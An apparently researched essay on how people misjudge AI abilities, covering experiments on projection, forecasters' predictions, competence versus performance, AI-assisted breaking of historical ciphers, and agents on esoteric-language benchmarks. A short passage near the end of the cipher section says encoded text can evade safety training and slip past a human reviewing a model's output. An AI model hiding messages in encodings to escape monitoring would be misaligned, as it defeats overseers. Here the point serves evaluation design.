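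In this experiment, success on a hard problem distorted people's judgement of the machine more than failure on an easy one did. One explanation Dreyfuss and Raux consider is that people also generalise directly between similar problems. Participants had to predict the result on a hard problem, which resembled the problem the machine had solved but not the one it had failed.

### Decisions to rely on AI

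Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment to test whether experience might correct such beliefs. For each of 60 problems, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it and saw whether their choice succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. The rest were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI still succeeded 66% of the time. At the end, participants assigned ten problems of each kind to people or the AI. The best policy was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

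Some participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with the same AI presented as a "black box". Of the 59 participants who had Morgan, 34% gave it all the problems, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

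Someone who projects completely could never settle on the best policy, because on seeing the AI beat people at hard problems, they would conclude that it had more ability and must also be better at the easy ones. Most participants avoided this mistake even with Morgan, so complete projection describes a minority of them. The mistake also made little difference to the score, since giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, against 14.4 under the best policy. An earlier round with 309 participants also found less over-adoption of the black box, but no increase in the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux attributed the lack of increase to participants misjudging how hard the two sets were for people, and in the later round they told participants the school level.

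People may also project when they judge how reasonable a wrong answer is. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a staff-checked answer. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real failures that parents rated as equally useless, although one mistake in each pair was more understandable. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, which is the more understandable mistake, or a discussion of baby food brands.

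In the field experiment, 905 parents and prospective parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two failures that were either understandable or strange. Their estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange failures. Participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles. Of those who had seen strange failures, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence. Dewey was highly accurate overall, and its strange failures occurred because it measures similarity between texts differently from a person.

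Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks, but did not find this. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so a smaller effect may exist. Participants' stated expectations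 of AI did shift more after errors on easy diagrams.

This result conflicts with projection less than it appears to. The participants who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams also saw it succeed at complex ones. Given the percentages in the table above, a system that fails the easy task and solves the hard one has a 38% chance of being strong, and a system that does the reverse has a 41% chance. The surprising failure and the surprising success therefore nearly cancel out. They cancel exactly in the Rasch model, the simplest model that examiners use, because only the number of correct answers affects its estimate of ability.

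Anthis and colleagues argue instead that users care about how clearly they can see where a tool works, and that a pattern of successes and failures unlike a person's need not put them off. People readily rely on calculators, for example, even though calculators are very unlike people. The experiment made the pattern easy to see because the tasks came roughly in order of difficulty and participants got a summary at the end. Under either explanation, projection should mislead people most when they see a single result, such as one striking failure that circulates online.

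Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the way GPT-4 did well at some tasks and badly at others that seemed similar. In their experiment with management consultants, access to GPT-4 could make the consultants' work worse when a task was beyond the model's abilities. The consultants were highly trained and familiar with this kind of work, but they misjudged which tasks the model could do.

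### The human generalisation function

People generalise from only some of the results they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied which ones in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers call the link between the observed answer and the new estimate the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

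For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. For instance, they inferred nothing about arithmetic from a correct answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates. These revisions were fairly predictable from the text of the two questions, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict them. Given one pair that led to a revision and one that did not, it rated the first as more likely to do so 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

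Generalising from one success can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If each subject supplies a third of the questions, a third of the second model's answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first can.

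To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared people's likely beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. When trusting a wrong answer counted the same as distrusting a right one, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. They then gave wrong answers 99 times the weight, which suits a user who will rely on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right. GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse where people choose to rely on them.

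The results support only the weaker conclusion that people were no better at foreseeing the mistakes of GPT-4, the strongest model, than those of Alpaca, a weak one. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance on those questions. The score also adjusts for the number of mistakes, so making fewer of them does not raise GPT-4's score. The beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think, based on participants who did not know which model they were judging.

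### Performance and competence

Philosophers have asked which inferences from success or failure are justified. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it out of anxiety despite knowing the subject.

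According to Millière and Rathkopf, AI researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to warn that a system may score well without being competent. They rarely warn that a competent system may score badly. In linguistics, too, critics have used the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to theory. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this may be premature. Anthropocentric bias means denying that a system has an ability because it fails, or succeeds, in a way that a person would not.

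Auxiliary oversight is the form of this bias that concerns failures. It is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test, when something incidental may have caused it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank that compared two ways of testing grammar. Models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar as well as a grasp of grammar itself.

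Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In a study of sentences with several nested clauses, people outperformed language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better. A model may also need more computation. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more. Evaluators can easily overlook such obstacles because people meet the same demands with little or no effort.

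Mechanistic chauvinism is the form of the bias in which people dismiss a system's success because the system did not reach it as a person would. Competence depends instead on whether the system's method works on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A system that looks up sums in a huge table is not competent at addition, because it can't handle a sum that is missing from the table. A network that has learned a general method is competent, even if no person has ever added that way.

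The opposite error is anthropomorphism, or reading human abilities into a system without enough evidence. Fluent output encourages it, because a person who can discuss a subject well usually has the simpler skills that go with it. Vafa and colleagues found a counterexample in Meta's Llama-2 model. It correctly answered a question about David Hume's theory of morality, but failed one that asked who had done something clearly wrong, a person who stabbed a man in the heart or a person who took away their son's games for skipping school. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right.

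Both warnings are sound, but the one about anthropocentric bias is easier to abuse. If any failure can be blamed on something incidental, no test can show that a system lacks an ability. For example, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or surpass the average person at puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

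Whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy is partly a matter of definition, but researchers can test whether it caused the failures by giving the model a counting tool, changing nothing else and seeing if the score recovers. Millière and Rathkopf want tests of this kind, as well as studies of what happens inside the model. They also respond to the objection that human thought is the right yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but argue that an ability should not have to resemble a human one to count.

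In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator often doesn't need to settle the philosophical question of whether a model is truly competent. If an attacker could easily supply a tool that the model lacked during the test, its failure without that tool provides little reassurance. A weapon recipe that the model has memorised is as harmful as one it understands. Competence matters when the evaluator wants to predict results on untested tasks.

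### Forecasts by specialists

Most participants in the experiments on projection were lay people. Professional evaluators know more about AI and see many results rather than one, but they could still project, and ordinary experience of AI may not be enough to prevent it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict how GPT-4o would choose for a human user in problems involving risk, delay and generosity. On average, the predictions were much closer to human choices than to the model's, and participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. However, the experiment concerned preferences rather than ability, and frequent chatbot use differs from professional testing.

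Recorded forecasts are the best available evidence on specialists. A 2022 tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, some experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared these predictions with what happened. The experts had given the scores that AI reached a probability of 21.4% on MATH (competition mathematics), 25% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 43.5% on QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups were even more surprised when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

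The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain these errors. They gave the lowest probabilities to the Olympiad, which very few people could win, and this is consistent with projection. But they also had to guess how fast models would improve over several years, so even someone who knew exactly which tasks were hard for models in 2022 could have made the same errors.

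That explanation applies less to forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey of 421 people. Of these, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. OpenAI's new o3 model raised some of the starting scores around the time of the survey.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
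| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for the extremely hard mathematics in FrontierMath and too low for the simple computer tasks in OSWorld. If respondents had relied mainly on how hard the tasks are for people, their forecasts should have been too low for FrontierMath and too high for OSWorld. The largest error was on Cybench. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found that some had cited how hard they expected the test to be instead of extending the trend in scores, while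 others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. A human sense of difficulty may account for part of the 20-point gap, but the explanations do not show how much.

Specialists in biology have both overestimated and underestimated AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to both and found that AI already matched the team. The model was OpenAI's o3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

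Specialists overestimated how much AI would help beginners with practical laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks, with or without AI models from mid-2025.

| Novices who complete all three tasks | With the internet only | With AI and the internet |
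|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Most of their error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual share, and thought that AI would add about ten percentage points. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it is for a beginner, so an evaluator who asks specialists how difficult a task is can get a poor estimate even of its difficulty for humans.

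None of these studies asked professional evaluators to see one result and predict another, as the mathematics participants did. The forecasts suggest that specialists do best when they can extend a series of earlier scores, as they could for FrontierMath. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. For a new kind of task, specialists have no earlier scores to extend and must rely on the same sense of difficulty as everyone else.

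## Ciphers and encoded text

The string "c3Vu" is the word "sun" in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data with 64 common characters. It means nothing to most people. Email programs use Base64 for attachments and web pages use it for small images, so the text and code that language models learn from contain plenty of it.

A person can read Base64 with a table and some patience. Computers store the letters s, u and n as 115, 117 and 110, which are 01110011, 01110101 and 01101110 in binary. Base64 joins these 24 digits and splits them into four groups of six: 011100, 110111, 010101 and 101110. These are 28, 55, 21 and 46 in decimal, which the table maps to the characters c, 3, V and u. A shift cipher is simpler. It moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so "sun" becomes "uwp" with a shift of 2 and "fha" with a shift of 13.

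A model may be able to skip the steps a person follows to decode text. It reads text as tokens rather than letters, and it learns in training which tokens are likely to come next. If the training text often shows an encoding beside its plain version, the model can learn to go directly from one to the other, much as a telegraph operator hears words in Morse code without counting dots. With a rare encoding, the model has to work out which letters each token contains before it can shift them. If this explanation is right, models struggle with encodings that are rare in training text, which are not necessarily the ones whose rules people find laborious.

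### Common and rare shifts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Because such models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, the researchers expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Neither factor should matter in a task that follows strict rules.

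Every shift cipher is equally hard for a person decoding with a table, but for someone counting in their head, a shift of 13 is the most laborious because it moves each letter as far as possible from its starting point. But people on internet forums use this shift, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who lost count would have produced misspelt words or gibberish, but GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence, so a tester who did not know the original might have thought it was correct.

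The same pattern appeared in other tasks, including Pig Latin, a children's game that rearranges the sounds of English words.

| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy on the favourable version | Accuracy on the unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Write a sentence in rot-13 | 21% (likely sentence) | 11% (unlikely sentence) |
| Reverse the order of some words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
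| Translate English into Pig Latin | 42% (common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested how much step-by-step working helps GPT-4 decode shift ciphers. They encoded seven-letter strings, from real words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", using all 25 shifts of the alphabet. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when the prompt asked only for the answer, but averaged 32% when the prompt showed how to decode one letter at a time.

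Step-by-step working did not remove the effects of training. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was. It generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again for shifts between 20 and 25, probably because moving a letter 25 places back is the same as moving it one place forward. Accuracy also peaked at a shift of 13, even though that shift takes the most steps when letters can move in either direction. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combined memory with genuine but error-prone reasoning.

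When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the task otherwise the same, GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, so the arithmetic was not the problem. The same model therefore failed almost always, about two-thirds of the time, or hardly ever, depending on the prompt and the symbols. The marking also made GPT-4 look worse at the letter version than it was, because an answer counted only if every letter was right. If a model decodes each letter correctly 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all seven letters right only 0.85^7, or 32%, of the time.

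These models date from 2023 and 2024. A current model working as an agent can write a short program that tries all 25 shifts in a fraction of a second, so how often each shift appeared in training matters much less.

*Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on harder material. The models were given images of old postcards and had to transcribe the symbols, then decipher them. Most of the senders had used simple substitution, in which each letter has a fixed replacement. The paper reports solutions to typical examples, but the researchers selected these, so the result does not give a success rate.

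Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, reported in February 2026 on the blog Cryptiana (2026) that AI had failed to solve a puzzle from a television series. The puzzle was a single 36-digit number. Its prime factors are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, which occur 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 times, and these counts, read as positions in the alphabet, spell "enigma". Tomokiyo called this a simple task and found it interesting that AI had failed. He does not name the model or say whether it could run code.

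### The historical ciphers of 2026

Earlier that year, specialists still saw AI as an assistant. In a feature carried by Hiru News, the researcher Waldispühl described deciphering a letter from the Thirty Years' War in which the writer had used up to eight different symbols for E. The work alternated between conventional software and a person who knew old German. Waldispühl thought AI might do it all independently "maybe at some point".

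In September, Carter Leffen, who is not a cryptographer, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to try to break the unbroken Enigma messages on the website of Crypto Cellar Research. Enigma was the German cipher machine of the Second World War. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the website's account of what followed. The model selected a message from 1941 and suspected a link with another message on the site. After many other attempts, it guessed that part of the text was the repeated place name "Rosenow". It wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the settings, and found the key.

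Leffen's success prompted an AI engineer, Carter Church, to try to decipher a letter to Napoleon's general Marmont. Church (2026) explains in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* that Napoleon ordered the letter in March 1809 to tell Marmont, who was isolated on the Adriatic coast, where the French and allied armies stood. It has one line of plain French and 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented symbols. Church had never broken a cipher before. He estimated that the Enigma work took about ten hours, but Tyson (2026) gave a longer time in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days*.

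The only known copy of the letter was a small reproduction in a 1969 French army journal, and the online scan has about 19 pixels for each sign. The cipher is homophonic, meaning common letters have several signs each, so a solver can't find E by looking for the most frequent sign. ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, a table compiled by the historian Daniel Tant, already provided a partial key. It gives 33 signs for letters, such as 47 and a triangle for C. It also lists common words but leaves their signs blank. Tant's values covered 435 of the letter's 1,300 signs.

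Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, according to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*. The model cut the image into rows, gave each different-looking mark a provisional name and filled in Tant's values. It then used simulated annealing, a search method that starts from a rough guess, makes small changes and mostly keeps those that improve the result. A change counted as an improvement if it made the sequences of three to five letters more like those in French texts by Hugo, Dumas and Marmont. Signs that repeatedly spoiled otherwise good French turned out to stand for whole words such as *vous* and *général*. The model checked each proposed value wherever the sign occurred. The work took about six hours.

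Church told Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key could produce coherent text that also fitted the history. A calculation supports this. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed roughly how long a message must be before only one key gives sensible text:

minimum length ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / redundancy per letter

Redundancy is the part of each character's information that the rest of the text makes predictable. It is about 3.2 bits in English and probably similar in French. If each of the enciphered letter's 155 different signs could stand for any of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there are 26^155 possible keys. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 729, by 3.2 gives a minimum length of about 230 signs. Signs for whole words raise the minimum, but probably not close to 1,300. A sign that occurs only once or twice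 can be wrong without making the rest unreadable.

German operators encrypted the First World War message with ADFGVX, a two-stage system (prinz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*). First, a grid based on a keyword replaces each letter with a pair of letters drawn from A, D, F, G, V and X. If the keyword is "house", "sun" becomes AG AF FV. The sender then writes these letters in rows under a keyword and sends the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters, which separates the two halves of each pair.

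Codebreakers had read hundreds of these messages, but more than a dozen remained unread, including one sent on 27 November 1918. GPT-6 Astra decrypted it with the keyword *Truppenverschiebung* ("troop movement"). According to the decrypted text, an English cruiser had reached Sevastopol and an allied squadron would follow on the 26th. A published history of German ciphers listed the keyword but dated its use from 9 December. The model suggested that the message had stayed unread because nobody had tried the keyword on a message sent twelve days earlier.

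The checks on these solutions vary in strength. Church asked Tomokiyo to verify the 1809 letter and published a script that reproduces the reading from the key. Crypto Cellar Research, which had listed the Enigma message as unbroken, published the account of how the model broke it. For the radio message, the model itself found the log of HMS Canterbury, which records the ship's arrival at Sevastopol on 24 November and the squadron's two days later. The match between the log and the decoded message is strong evidence, but prinz mentions no outside check, and Williams (2026) was also cautious in *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally*.

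By mid-October, AI had solved most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list within about a month, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). This is better evidence than the individual stories because people rarely publicise failed attempts, whereas the list existed before anyone knew which ciphers the models could solve.

### Persistence and ability

"What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told the news agency AFP. He said historians have more important problems, so they often leave ciphers like this one alone. If so, this cipher went unsolved for two centuries more for lack of attention than because it was difficult.

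The 1809 letter fits this explanation well. Tomokiyo's list quoted only its first line. Daniel Bourdeau, who had deciphered or partly deciphered more than thirty ciphers from such lists in a few weeks, apparently also with AI, did not solve this one. The most recent solver could not find the coded text and wrote, "There is nothing to work on". The journal was already in an online archive. Once Church had found the page and the partial key, only a long but fairly standard search remained.

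People have also solved old ciphers quickly once somebody drew attention to them. In August 2025, Ruth Selman of the UK National Archives published a challenge to decipher a letter that William Perwich had sent from the French court in 1670. Selman's *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* reported two solutions by late September. Both contained court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day. Languagehat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered* names the solvers as Matthew Brown, working alone, and a team of George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Tomokiyo. The letter had gone unread for 355 years, but once skilled people worked on it, they deciphered it in less than two months. In February 2026, Brown took under a week to break a cipher that Tomokiyo had made up as a challenge.

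But older models were no less persistent, and they failed. One tester at the testing company Vals AI had spent months trying to get models to solve an unsolved cipher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first leading model to produce a verified solution, with little more than a goal, some encouragement and a few constraints. This is only one tester's account, but the historian Benjamin Breen saw a similar change. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he argued that historians working with the newest models could make many discoveries, and that this was not true a year earlier.

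Experts, including Lasry, had worked on the series, so a simple shortage of attention doesn't explain why the radio messages went unsolved either. The experts seem to have lacked a reason to try a key outside its recorded dates. A solver that needs very little effort for each attempt can try unlikely options that a person would sensibly skip. This kind of persistence helps only if the solver can also carry out the decryption and recognise German when it appears.

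Many solvable ciphers were still on the lists in 2026, probably because few people had worked on them, but the rush of solutions that September was more likely due to better models. "Unsolved for 200 years" is weak evidence that a cipher is hard for humans unless somebody knows how many capable people tried it, and nobody knows that for the 1809 letter. An evaluator who took the phrase at face value would have overestimated the task's difficulty and might then have read too much into the model's success.

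Some ciphers are hard to solve however long people work on them. Tomokiyo expects a few to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. Short messages are a particular problem because, below the minimum length given by Shannon's formula, several keys produce sensible text and nothing in the message shows which is right. A passage in a 1574 letter by the French ambassador to Denmark may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov recovered the cipher in early 2026 by finding another letter with the decipherment in its margin.

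K4, the last part of the coded text on the sculpture *Kryptos* at CIA headquarters, has only 97 characters. Despite plenty of attention, enthusiasts had failed to break it for 35 years when the sculptor, Jim Sanborn, auctioned the secret in November 2025. He had received tens of thousands of supposed solutions, a number inflated by what Cryptiana calls "meaningless" AI-generated ones. Tomokiyo suspects that errors in the encryption made the puzzle unfair.

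Breen's conditions for success are a better guide than a cipher's age to how hard the cipher will be for a model. According to Breen, models do best when experts have already listed the problems, the data are online, custom-written code helps, and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. The 1809 letter met all these conditions, but only after Church had located the image.

### Testing beyond plain English

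Evaluators who write their questions in plain English test only part of what a model can read and write. They may leave out encoded text because it looks too hard, or because no ordinary user would type it. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people tend to reveal the abilities that models share with people and miss the weaknesses peculiar to models. Such tests can also miss strengths peculiar to models, such as the ability to read encoded text. Safety training also does not always carry over to unusual forms of text.

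A test needs more than one encoding, because GPT-4's success with rot-13 was a poor guide to its performance with a shift of 12, although a person who can decode one can decode the other. A fairer test would put the same harmless questions in plain English and in both common and rare encodings, and report a separate score for each. Running it with and without a tool for writing code would show whether the model reads an encoding directly or has to work it out. This difference matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its output, because a reviewer may dismiss a string like "c3Vu" as noise when another model can read it as a word.

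## Unfamiliar languages

A code such as Base64 replaces symbols by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule can read any message. A new language is harder because the learner has to express familiar ideas with different building blocks. People who can program usually find a second programming language easier than the first, since they already understand loops and conditions. Someone who expects the same of a language model will take its failure in an obscure programming language as a sign that it never understood programming.

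*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. Befunge-98 arranges commands on a grid that the computer can move through in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, with the calculations written as dialogue. Unlambda has functions but no variables. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code collections as each of these languages.

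The test has 80 problems in four groups, from easy (adding two numbers) to extra hard (finding the longest rising sequence in a list). Before testing any model, an author sorted the problems by how complex the solution would be in an ordinary programming language. Sharma and Chopra then tried five prompting strategies:

- **Zero-shot:** the model gets the problem and the language's documentation.
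- **Few-shot:** it also gets three solved examples.
- **Self-scaffolding:** the researchers run its program, show it the errors and the expected output, and let it revise the program up to five times.
- **Textual self-scaffolding:** a second model comments on each failure in words.
- **ReAct:** one model plans the solution, another writes the code and a third analyses the failures.

The two strategies that used several models also had a limit of five rounds. In Python, GPT-5.4 xhigh (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. GPT-5.4 xhigh also had the best result in an esoteric language, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with self-scaffolding. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, or any above the easy group in the other esoteric languages. Solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and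 a critic or planner did no better than plain error messages.

The *EsoLang-Bench* project page calls this "a hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities beyond the simplest tasks". Sharma and Chopra considered the objection that the problems were too hard, and replied that models had already done well at olympiad mathematics. They thought the models lacked basic knowledge of the languages because little training text contains them, and that better ways of revising code would not fix this. But they expected future models to score higher.

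One of them had also used the documentation to write solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, which was evidence that it was sufficient. But that author could check each solution in an interpreter, a program that runs the code, and the paper mentions no limit on attempts. The models could not run code themselves and were allowed at most five revisions. The human and the models therefore worked under different conditions, as in the comparison on nested sentences, where people first seemed to beat language models.

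### The same problems for an agent

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six agents on the 80 problems. Each agent worked through all the problems for one language in a single session. It could use files and a command line, run the interpreter any number of times, and make three graded submissions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

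| Problems solved, out of 80 | GPT-5.4 xhigh with its best prompting strategy | GPT-5.4 xhigh as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 |
| Average | 5% | 99.7% |

The agents had less help in one respect than the prompted models that revised their programs. Those models saw the expected output of the tests used to score them, while the agents never saw it and had to invent their own test inputs.

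The March version of *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the nine Befunge-98 solutions and the five Brainfuck solutions to GPT-5.2, but the revised version gives the same figures for GPT-5.4 xhigh. If the figures belong to the older model, part of the improvement came from using a newer model. The March version also reports results for agents with an interpreter. The best of them, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, solved only 11 of the Brainfuck problems, so an interpreter alone was not enough to reach 79. The rise came from a newer model, a more generous set-up or both.

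The zero for Whitespace is a clearer case of a poor set-up. Sharma and Chopra confirmed that the models could copy a correct Whitespace program exactly, but when asked to write one, the models kept adding visible text, which the interpreter rejected. Under the language's rules, the interpreter should have ignored the visible characters, although the spaces in the added text would probably have broken the programs anyway. An agent can avoid the problem by having a script write the file. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote an 84-line tool for producing Whitespace code before it attempted the first problem.

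### Writing a program that writes the program

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Two commands move a pointer along the row, two raise or lower the current cell by one, two read or print a character, and two mark the start and end of a loop. A program that reads a line of text and prints it back needs only five characters, `,[.,]`.

Adding two numbers sounds only slightly harder, and both problems are in the easy group. But Brainfuck reads the digits 5 and 7 as the character codes 53 and 55, so a program that simply adds them gets 108 and prints the letter "l". A correct program has to convert characters into digits and handle minus signs and totals too large for one cell. Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. The grouping,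 based on ordinary programming, thus put a task solved in five characters at the same level as one solved in 24,500.

GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote generators of much the same kind. The method works like this:

1. The agent writes Python code that records where the pointer is and gives each memory cell a name, such as "digit" or "carry".
2. It adds functions for basic operations, such as emptying or copying a cell. Suppose the pointer is at cell 7 and the agent wants to add 5 to cell 3. The function works out that cell 3 is four places to the left and writes `<<<<+++++`.
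3. It combines these functions into larger ones that read a number, add digit by digit and print the result.
4. It runs the Python program, which saves the finished Brainfuck code to a file.
5. It tests that file in the interpreter. If the output is wrong, it corrects the Python and generates a new file instead of editing the Brainfuck.
6. It submits the file and keeps the functions for later problems.

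The instructions did not suggest this approach. When the researchers told the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. These figures may overstate how much the approach helped, because the researchers also took away the command line, which may have hindered the agents in other ways. The generators did not need to be in Python. Sharma and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust.

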